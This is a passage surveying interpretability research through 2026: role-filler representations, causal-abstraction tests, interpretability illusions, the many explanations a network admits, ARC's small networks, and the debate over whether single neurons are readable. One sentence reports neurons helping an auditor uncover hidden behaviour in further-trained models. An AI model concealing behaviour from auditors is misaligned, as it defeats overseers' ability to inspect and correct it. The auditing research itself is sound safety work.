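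The lens can also miss concepts that need several tokens or have no name, because it looks for directions associated with single tokens. The damage from ablating the directions it finds shows that the model relies on them, but not that they include all the concepts it reasons with.

### Who did what to whom

A list of active concepts doesn't record how they are related. "The spy helped the poet" and "The poet helped the spy" contain the same concepts, and a model has to distinguish them somehow. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) discusses one possible solution, the tensor product representation, which combines each element, or filler, with the role it plays. The model would represent the first sentence like this:

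| | Helper | Person helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spy | 1 | 0 |
| Poet | 0 | 1 |

The second sentence would have its 1s in the other two cells. More generally, each filler and each role is a list of numbers. Multiplying every number in a filler by every number in its role gives a table, and the sum of the tables for all the pairs represents the sentence. Subtracting the table for "spy as helper" and adding one for another person in that role changes who helped.

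*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, an August 2026 preprint, introduces DISCOVER, a method for testing whether networks use such representations. DISCOVER approximates a network's activations with a formula of this kind, replaces the real activations with the approximation, and checks whether the network still gives the same answers. The paper's largest tests used GPT-OSS, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

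The preprint compares several ways of assigning roles, some of which allow only one pair of filler and role per token, while others include information about earlier tokens. Roles designed for the specific task worked best on all six tasks. When the formula using these roles replaced the real activations, the largest change in the model's accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic. This suggests that each token's activations combine several pieces of information. However, people chose the roles, and a more detailed formula can fit the activations more easily.

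Editing a model's representations is a stricter test. The science news site Techno-Science describes an edit to the calculation −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the model's representation of 3 with that of 8. The model answered −34, which is correct for −2 + 8 × −4. They could also edit the representations of sentences to move an adjective from one character to another. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected answer in 90.3% of cases on average.

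Such edits are good evidence that GPT-OSS uses information about roles on these tasks. The result depends on putting the new element in the right role, which is hard to explain if the model stores only an unordered collection of words. But finding that the model has stored 3 as the number to be multiplied by −4 does not explain how it multiplies them, just as finding the helix did not explain how GPT-J adds.

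## Whether the evidence can single out one algorithm, 2021–2026

The edits to GPT-OSS tested whether changing an internal value changes the answer as a known calculation predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) had already turned this idea into a general test of whether an algorithm describes a network. The test uses causal abstraction, a relation between a detailed system and a simpler description of it. Each intermediate value in the algorithm must correspond to a place in the network, and replacing the state at that place must change the network's output exactly as replacing the value changes the algorithm's output.

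### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first calculates x + y and then adds z. A researcher picks some neurons as the place where the network might store x + y. She runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activations of these neurons, and inserts them while the network processes (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, this swap changes the partial sum from 3 to 9 and the answer from 6 to 12. Other contents would give other answers:

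| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 12 |
| x only | 9 |
| The total, x + y + z | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

A single swap might give 12 by accident, so the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs. The place that holds z needs the same test.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT was 88% accurate and partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A recurrent network was only 46% accurate and showed no such structure, so a network can fail the test. But the training also covered the relations between corresponding phrases, which are the algorithm's intermediate values, so the match is weak evidence that networks learn such steps without being directly trained on them.

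Since a network may spread a value over many neurons, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search. This method rotates the axes of a layer, as Bau and colleagues did with their image network, but uses gradient descent to find the rotation that makes the swaps work best. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. On a simple reasoning task, the language model Alpaca scored around 85%, even on tests that differed from the examples used for the search.

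### A pathway the network does not normally use

A search for directions that change the output may find some that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies a number x. Its hidden units h1, h2 and h3 have the activations x, 0 and x, and its output is 2·h2 + h3. Only h3 carries x to the output, because h1 has no effect and h2 is always 0.

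The activations are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Patching from 5 into 1 only along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 changes the activations to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as after patching h3. Along the patched direction, the two inputs differ only because of h1, which can't affect the output. The patch changes the output through h2, which never changes on real inputs.

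MLP layers in transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues returned to the task with Mary and John and searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They looked in one MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant and in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the other name.

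| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the "disconnected part" is the part that doesn't affect where the name movers attend. Removing it hardly changed the effect of the residual stream direction, but the direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the model's confidence in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

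Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as an ordinary feature of distributed representations. The direction in the MLP layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of almost half the logit difference is still large for one component, since three such components together would change the prediction.

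Wu and colleagues also applied the test for illusions to h3, the unit that everyone agrees carries the number. After they removed the disconnected part of this direction, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h3. However, the output is 1.8 only if the remaining direction is left shorter than before. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5, but the same is true of the supposedly illusory direction. The toy network is too small to settle the dispute, and Makelov and colleagues themselves call its distinction between the directions artificial. Their evidence from GPT-2 is stronger, because the effect disappears when they patch the whole layer.

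### Many explanations of one network

Even a perfect score may not show which algorithm a network uses. Suppose a layer of the adding network holds x, y and z in three neurons, and the next layer adds all three in one step. The researcher can still find a direction for x + y. Setting this sum to 9 without changing x − y turns (1, 2, 3) into (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12, as it would if it first calculated x + y. The hypothesis that the network first calculates y + z passes too. Taking y + z from (4, 5, 6) without changing y − z turns (1, 2, 3) into (1, 5, 6), which also gives 12. Both hypotheses would pass every possible swap, although the network calculates neither partial sum.

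Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a network can pass the field's tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits that do the task perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons with logic gates such as "and" and "or". They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched them. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

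As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts from algorithms. The method that starts from algorithms found exactly one explanation for fewer than 2% of the networks, and the method that starts from circuits did so for none. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

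Some of this variety arises because Méloux and colleagues used binary labels, while a neuron can hold a count, as h1 does in the counting network for exclusive-or. With a cut-off of 0.5, h1 looks like "at least one input is on", and with a cut-off of 1.5 it looks like "both are on". They also accepted circuits on accuracy alone, without the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used. The large totals therefore show that these tests can't distinguish between incompatible accounts, not that a network runs thousands of algorithms.

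### When the map does the work

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's values. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes the test on a given network, if these conditions hold:

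- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps with values that real inputs can produce. The second and third conditions suggest why it holds. If the activations identify the input, the map can compute any intermediate value the algorithm uses, even if the network never calculates it. After a swap, the map can select an activation that leads to the required output, so the map carries out the algorithm instead of the network. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some networks don't meet these two conditions.

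They also tested networks that fail the last condition because they cannot do the task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm first determines whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the name to output. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size.

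The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, including the start, so its success is not evidence of what the model had learned. The linear map scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model.

A second experiment used small networks that check whether two pairs of inputs are either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the match with the expected algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest where the network uses the intermediate values. With nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. But one candidate algorithm, which begins by copying the first input, scored only around 50% with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so training may still fail to find it.

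### What to require beyond a successful swap

The most direct response is to allow only linear maps. This prevents the map from doing complicated calculations, and in the 410-million-weight model the linear score followed the model's own performance fairly closely. But the score sometimes exceeded that performance, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. The restriction also assumes that networks store the relevant values linearly, which is something researchers want to find out. And it doesn't solve every problem described here, since Makelov and colleagues' directions and both partial sums in the adding network are linear.

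Researchers can also require a map to work on new examples. Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training examples. This check helps catch maps that memorise, but it would not have exposed the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer, because its effect persisted when Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Detecting an unused pathway requires a different control, such as patching the whole layer.

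Méloux and colleagues consider a third response, which is to accept several explanations if each helps to predict or control the network, much as physicists describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. Two accounts can also be compatible if they describe the network at different levels of detail, as McCracken and colleagues argued for the Clock and the Pizza. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and circuit scores vary with the method of ablation.

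How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to change the adding network's answer from 6 to 12 can use either partial sum. But testing the claim that the network calculates x + y first requires reading the weights, which would show that it adds all three numbers at once. The evidence that networks do modular addition by adding angles is unusually strong because researchers read the weights.

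### The same picture from different parts

Different internal processes can also produce the same output but differ greatly in how easy they are to understand or change. Kumar and colleagues propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that gradient descent tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured when the network splits what should be one concept into separate, redundant pieces, and entangled when things that should be independent affect each other.

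For example, a network could draw a symmetrical face by calculating one eye and using it on both sides. In a fractured network, each eye would have its own calculation, so making one larger would leave the other unchanged. If the network were also entangled, the same change might distort the mouth.

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each generate a single image. A hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form an image, so a person can see what each neuron contributes. The researchers compared networks trained by gradient descent with networks evolved through an open-ended search. Both kinds produced the same image, but the trained networks were fractured and entangled, while the evolved ones mostly were not.

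This shows that a perfect output doesn't guarantee well-organised internals, but it is limited evidence about deep learning in general. A network that only has to reproduce one image gains little from calculating an eye once and reusing it, whereas reusable steps such as induction help a language model handle text it has never seen. The networks being compared also differed in more than their training algorithm, since the evolved ones produced many other images before reaching their final ones.

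*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis as a claim about interventions, that two networks can have identical outputs on ordinary inputs but respond differently when someone changes their internal states. This theoretical paper doesn't test the claim, but its version suggests a way to test it in larger models, by editing one concept and checking whether related answers change together and unrelated ones stay the same.

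### Small networks without a full explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has published a collection of trained networks that are small enough to print on a page but still hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

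| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's assessment at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

ARC's standard is much stricter than requiring a successful swap. An explanation must make it possible to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. In practice, ARC asks whether this estimate is as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random examples, using the same amount of computation. For the smallest network, the reasoning gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, with a handful of operations.

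A full understanding also must not depend on too many unexplained coincidences. ARC counts these in bits, so a check with two equally likely results adds one bit. Explaining the smallest network took about 40 bits, including 22 for two pairs of coefficients that almost exactly matched. ARC considers this acceptable because training probably had to make the coefficients match. Checking a deeper network region by region would require far more bits than its weights contain.

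Parts of the 432-weight network are nevertheless easy to read. Two of its 16 neurons, here called a and b, approximately follow these rules when the next number, x, arrives:

- new a = ReLU(a + b)
- new b = ReLU(x − a − b)

Starting from 0, the list 3, 5, 4 gives:

| Next number | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum a + b is the largest number so far, and a is the largest before the latest one arrived. Three more neurons help calculate the maximum with one number left out. This is useful because leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum to 4, the second-largest number, while leaving out either of the others doesn't change it.

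ARC extended this idea into a handwritten network with 22 hidden neurons, which reached 99% accuracy, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handwritten version. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many more connections, and the small errors in the approximate rules add up. By a less demanding standard, the five readable neurons might count as a success, and they are good evidence that training produced identifiable steps. But they were not enough to explain why the network's accuracy is 95.3%.

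## The return to single neurons, 2026

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and weight decomposition replace a network's neurons with new units, and what they find depends partly on how researchers build those units. Studying neurons directly avoids this problem because they are already part of the network. In 2026, several groups went back to doing so and reported that neurons in large language models are more useful, and easier to describe, than the audits of 2023 suggested.

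### Circuits made of neurons

Many recent language models have gated MLP layers. For each neuron, the layer calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and the neuron's activation is

h = g · σ(g) · u.

The function σ gives a number close to 0 if g is very negative and close to 1 if g is very positive, so g works like a gate. If g = 3, the activation is 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −6, the gate is almost closed, and u = 2 gives only −0.03. Each neuron also has an output vector w, a fixed list of numbers. The layer multiplies w by h and adds the result to the residual stream.

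In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the layer's output instead of the activations h. Suppose only one neuron is active, with h = 2 and w = (1, −1, 0.5). The layer's output is (2, −2, 1), so a circuit described in terms of outputs needs three entries to represent one neuron's activity. The gate also acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training, while nothing comparable ties features to the individual numbers in the output.

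To test this, Arora and colleagues used sentences in which Llama 3.1 8B must predict either a singular or a plural verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, "have" should get a higher logit than "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences of each kind to find the neurons with the largest effects. They then tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs, replacing the activation of every neuron outside it with its average. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs.

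Sparse autoencoders still had a small advantage until the researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's effect. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the singular and plural sentences by the gradient of the logit difference. This can be inaccurate because the gradient itself changes between the two sentences. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points in between. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one calculation:

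1. Run the model on the sentence and fix the attention weights, the values of σ(g) and the scaling factors at the values they have there.
2. Wherever the model multiplies two varying quantities, halve the gradient. In 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient would credit each with 6, or 12 in total. Halving credits each with 3, which adds up to the actual product.
3. Multiply each neuron's change in activation by the resulting gradient, and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

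With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve its preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of that preference. These circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features, and testing them in the original model introduced no reconstruction errors.

Subject-verb agreement is a fairly easy case, since Schiffman found that a single direction largely controls it. Ablating the whole circuit is also an easier test than removing carefully chosen parts, the test that exposed the largest gaps in Wang and colleagues' circuit. And 200 neurons can have many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections as well, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

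### Dallas and Austin again

Arora and colleagues also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' capital-city experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions. For the question about Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons. Each already had an automatically written description, and the researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

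Changing the activations of a group changed the model's answer as expected for every group except "state". For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The researchers had considerable freedom in choosing the 23 neurons and how strongly to change each group. Some labels are also loose. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is associated with words ending in "un". Still, they found similar intermediate steps in a different model, using a different kind of unit. This makes it less likely that the Texas step in the earlier experiment was an artifact of the transcoder. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has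 too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### A new reading of two old examples

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped analyse the curve detectors in InceptionV1, proposed a reason why neurons might work so well as units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that he and other researchers misread the best-known evidence for neurons with unrelated meanings. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Goodfire has a commercial interest in networks being readable, although Cammarata is also revising conclusions he helped make famous.

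One of these is about the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues found no property that these had in common. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's.

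The pool table and the bullet train make the new reading more convincing, because nobody would expect them to activate a neuron for cats and cars. But a V shape alone doesn't explain why feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. HeadTopics reports that a 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. So the neuron may respond both to a V shape and to details of particular objects. Drawings of plain V shapes could help separate these effects, as drawn curves did for the curve detectors.

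The other example is a circuit in which a neuron that detects cars connects to several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores the car as a combination of dog neurons and later neurons recover it. This could work in principle. Suppose a car raises the activation of each of four dog neurons by 0.5, whereas one breed of dog raises only one of them, by 1. A later neuron with a weight of 0.5 from each dog neuron and a constant of −0.6 would have an activation of 0.4 for the car and 0 for the dog.

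Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, so the network is not storing the car there for later use. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If he is right, the car circuit is no longer evidence for superposition. Superposition may still occur elsewhere in InceptionV1, possibly in Gorton's curve features, which are spread over several neurons.

### How a neuron can acquire distant meanings

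Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one thing also comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". "Do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think they were unrelated.

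Which features share a neuron is largely arbitrary under superposition, but under recursive generalization it reflects what the network treats as similar. The two hypotheses therefore predict different things about training, and if Cammarata is right, a neuron's new meanings should usually develop from its old ones. He retrained the original InceptionV1 and reports seeing this even in the least readable neurons he could find.

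A simple pattern can also be hard to see in unfamiliar text. In a passage of the essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali showed that they contained "pr" too. The example is persuasive because anyone can check whether the letters are there.

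Whether a neuron's meanings are related is much harder to check. People can link almost any two ideas through a few intermediate ones, so finding a link after the fact is weak evidence. A useful baseline would mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and measure how often raters still find a connection. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence because it shows the order in which the meanings appeared.

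### The retrained InceptionV1

Cammarata also argues that InceptionV1's later layers were hard to read because the network had learned badly. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same and retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

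Changing the architecture removed the problem without adding neurons, which suggests that a shortage of neurons had not forced unrelated features together. The retrained versions also varied 300-fold in size. In smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. Cammarata concludes that a network with too little room uses broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things.

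This is evidence against superposition as the main cause of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, but not against the toy model of superposition. The evidence also depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret. Architecture can make neurons easier or harder to read. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, another change intended to improve training, the number of interpretable units dropped sharply. The success of one set of changes therefore doesn't show that most trained networks have readable neurons.

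### From 1.7% to 90%

For language models, Cammarata relies on what he describes as a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

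In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found good explanations for only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The two percentages are not directly comparable, as thezvi also points out. Hindustan Times reports a third figure, from Cammarata's recent work on the older model, that makes it easier to see why:

| Year | Model | What was assessed | Standard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
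| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A written explanation predicts the activations well | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The first two rows concern the same model, so the increase from 2023 to 2026 must come from better tools and a more generous standard, not from more readable neurons. The figures don't show how much each contributed. The remaining difference between 70% and 90% could come from the newer model, or from counting poles instead of neurons. A neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative doesn't have a single meaning, even though each of its poles does.

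Cammarata warns against treating 90% as a precise measurement. The figure depends on how far a rater looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated until he noticed that they occurred where the next word was "boat". The tool had analyzed only the preceding text.

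### Strong activations and short descriptions

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them.

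Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They selected these activations separately each time the model ran, and a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next, so the result does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are unnecessary. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

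A 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it appears to. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 4.8% rise was equivalent to undoing almost three quarters of the training. The relationship will be different in a larger model, but a small percentage is not enough to establish that little was lost. Sparse activity doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning, as Bricken and colleagues showed with very sparse models.

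The companion paper therefore also examines what the neurons do. For each neuron, it traces which earlier components activate it and which later ones use its output, then groups similar cases into modes. Most neurons have a single mode or one that is far more important than the rest. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but say that the number of important modes is usually small.

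The analysis includes random-direction baselines, the kind of comparison Bau and colleagues made by rotating their image network. The baselines matter because a grouping method might find only a few modes in any mixture of neurons, and finding few in a single neuron would then be weak evidence about neurons in particular.

Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

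- **Detection:** Given a description, a language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage that such a test could recover after ablating the neuron.
- **Synthesis:** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

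Random text makes detection fairly easy. A description that only mentions Colorado would do well even if the neuron responded just to Denver, because random passages rarely mention either. Simulation is harder because it requires predicting the activation's strength at each token, and it measures whether the prediction is useful to the model. For example, if ablating a neuron adds 12 units of loss and the best possible simulation would remove 10, a score of 73% means the description removes 7.3. Synthesis is good evidence about what activates a neuron most strongly but, like feature visualisation, reveals less about weaker activations.

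### What neurons write

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still contribute the same thing each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons' output vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which associates directions in a model's activations with tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

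Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

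These results don't rule out polysemantic neurons in the usual sense. A neuron always writes a multiple of the same vector, so the "John" neuron is still active for two different reasons, and anyone predicting when it will be active has to know both. The 1% also depends on the lens, which can miss a concept that doesn't correspond to a single token.

Even if descriptions of neurons are incomplete, the neurons can compete with trained tools on some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the activations steered the models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour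 in models that had received further training.

Other work still divides neurons into smaller parts. ROTATE, a method by Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), converts a neuron's weights into a score for every token in the vocabulary and measures the kurtosis of these scores. Kurtosis is high when a few scores are much more extreme than the rest. It is about 98 if one token in a hundred has a score of 10 and the others have 0, but 1 if half the tokens have a score of 1 and half have −1. ROTATE rotates the weights to make the kurtosis as high as possible, and can separate one neuron into several "vocabulary channels" without running the model on any text.

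Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons with a single coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis already. But maximising kurtosis, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, favours a particular kind of answer, so the channels may reflect separate functions within a neuron, or they may divide one broad function more finely than the network does.

### A smaller share but a larger number

The figures of 92.2% and 2.9% come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) covers 23 openly available models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, inneratom-ai allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model needed to keep for each token.

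In all four families of ordinary models, in which every neuron is available for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Weights in smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
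|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are far higher than the 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuits because these neurons have to preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict text, while a circuit for verb agreement only has to preserve the difference between two forms of a verb. Even if every neuron could be perfectly described in one sentence, a nearly complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes a single token would take 286,000 sentences.

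Part of the increase may come from how inneratom-ai set the limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. For models with losses of 3 and 2, the permitted increases in loss are 0.087 and 0.058, so the test is stricter for the better model. This probably can't account for a twentyfold increase, but it makes models harder to compare.

The mixture-of-experts model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has a shared expert, which processes every token. They left it untouched and did not include it in the 92.2%. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule instead of 7.8%. With all the neurons ranked together, the model needed 12%.

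The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent only French text to one expert, every neuron in that expert would appear to respond only to French, and so would a random direction. To test for this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their selectivity came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model from the companion paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

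The replication weakens the claim that large models are simple in practice. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, because it measures how many neurons matter, not how many have one meaning. inneratom-ai announced a separate study to test that figure by having people or models label neurons.

### What counts as one meaning, and what a list leaves out

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and earlier reverse-engineered how a network does modular addition, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

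Someone studying how the "do it yourself" neuron developed could reasonably treat "iy" and "do it yourself" as one meaning with an offshoot, but they are two different things to someone studying what the neuron contributes to a particular sentence. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata says researchers should treat such a neuron as one unit with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. That is a reasonable way to study neurons, but it makes the 90% figure a weaker claim than many readers probably took it to be.

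Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and descriptions of the individual neurons would not reveal this. Even GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs.

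Cammarata thinks large networks could be easier to study than their size suggests. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece that researchers understand limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which he finds easier to recognise. But he says it is highly speculative to hope that these two effects will be most of what researchers need.

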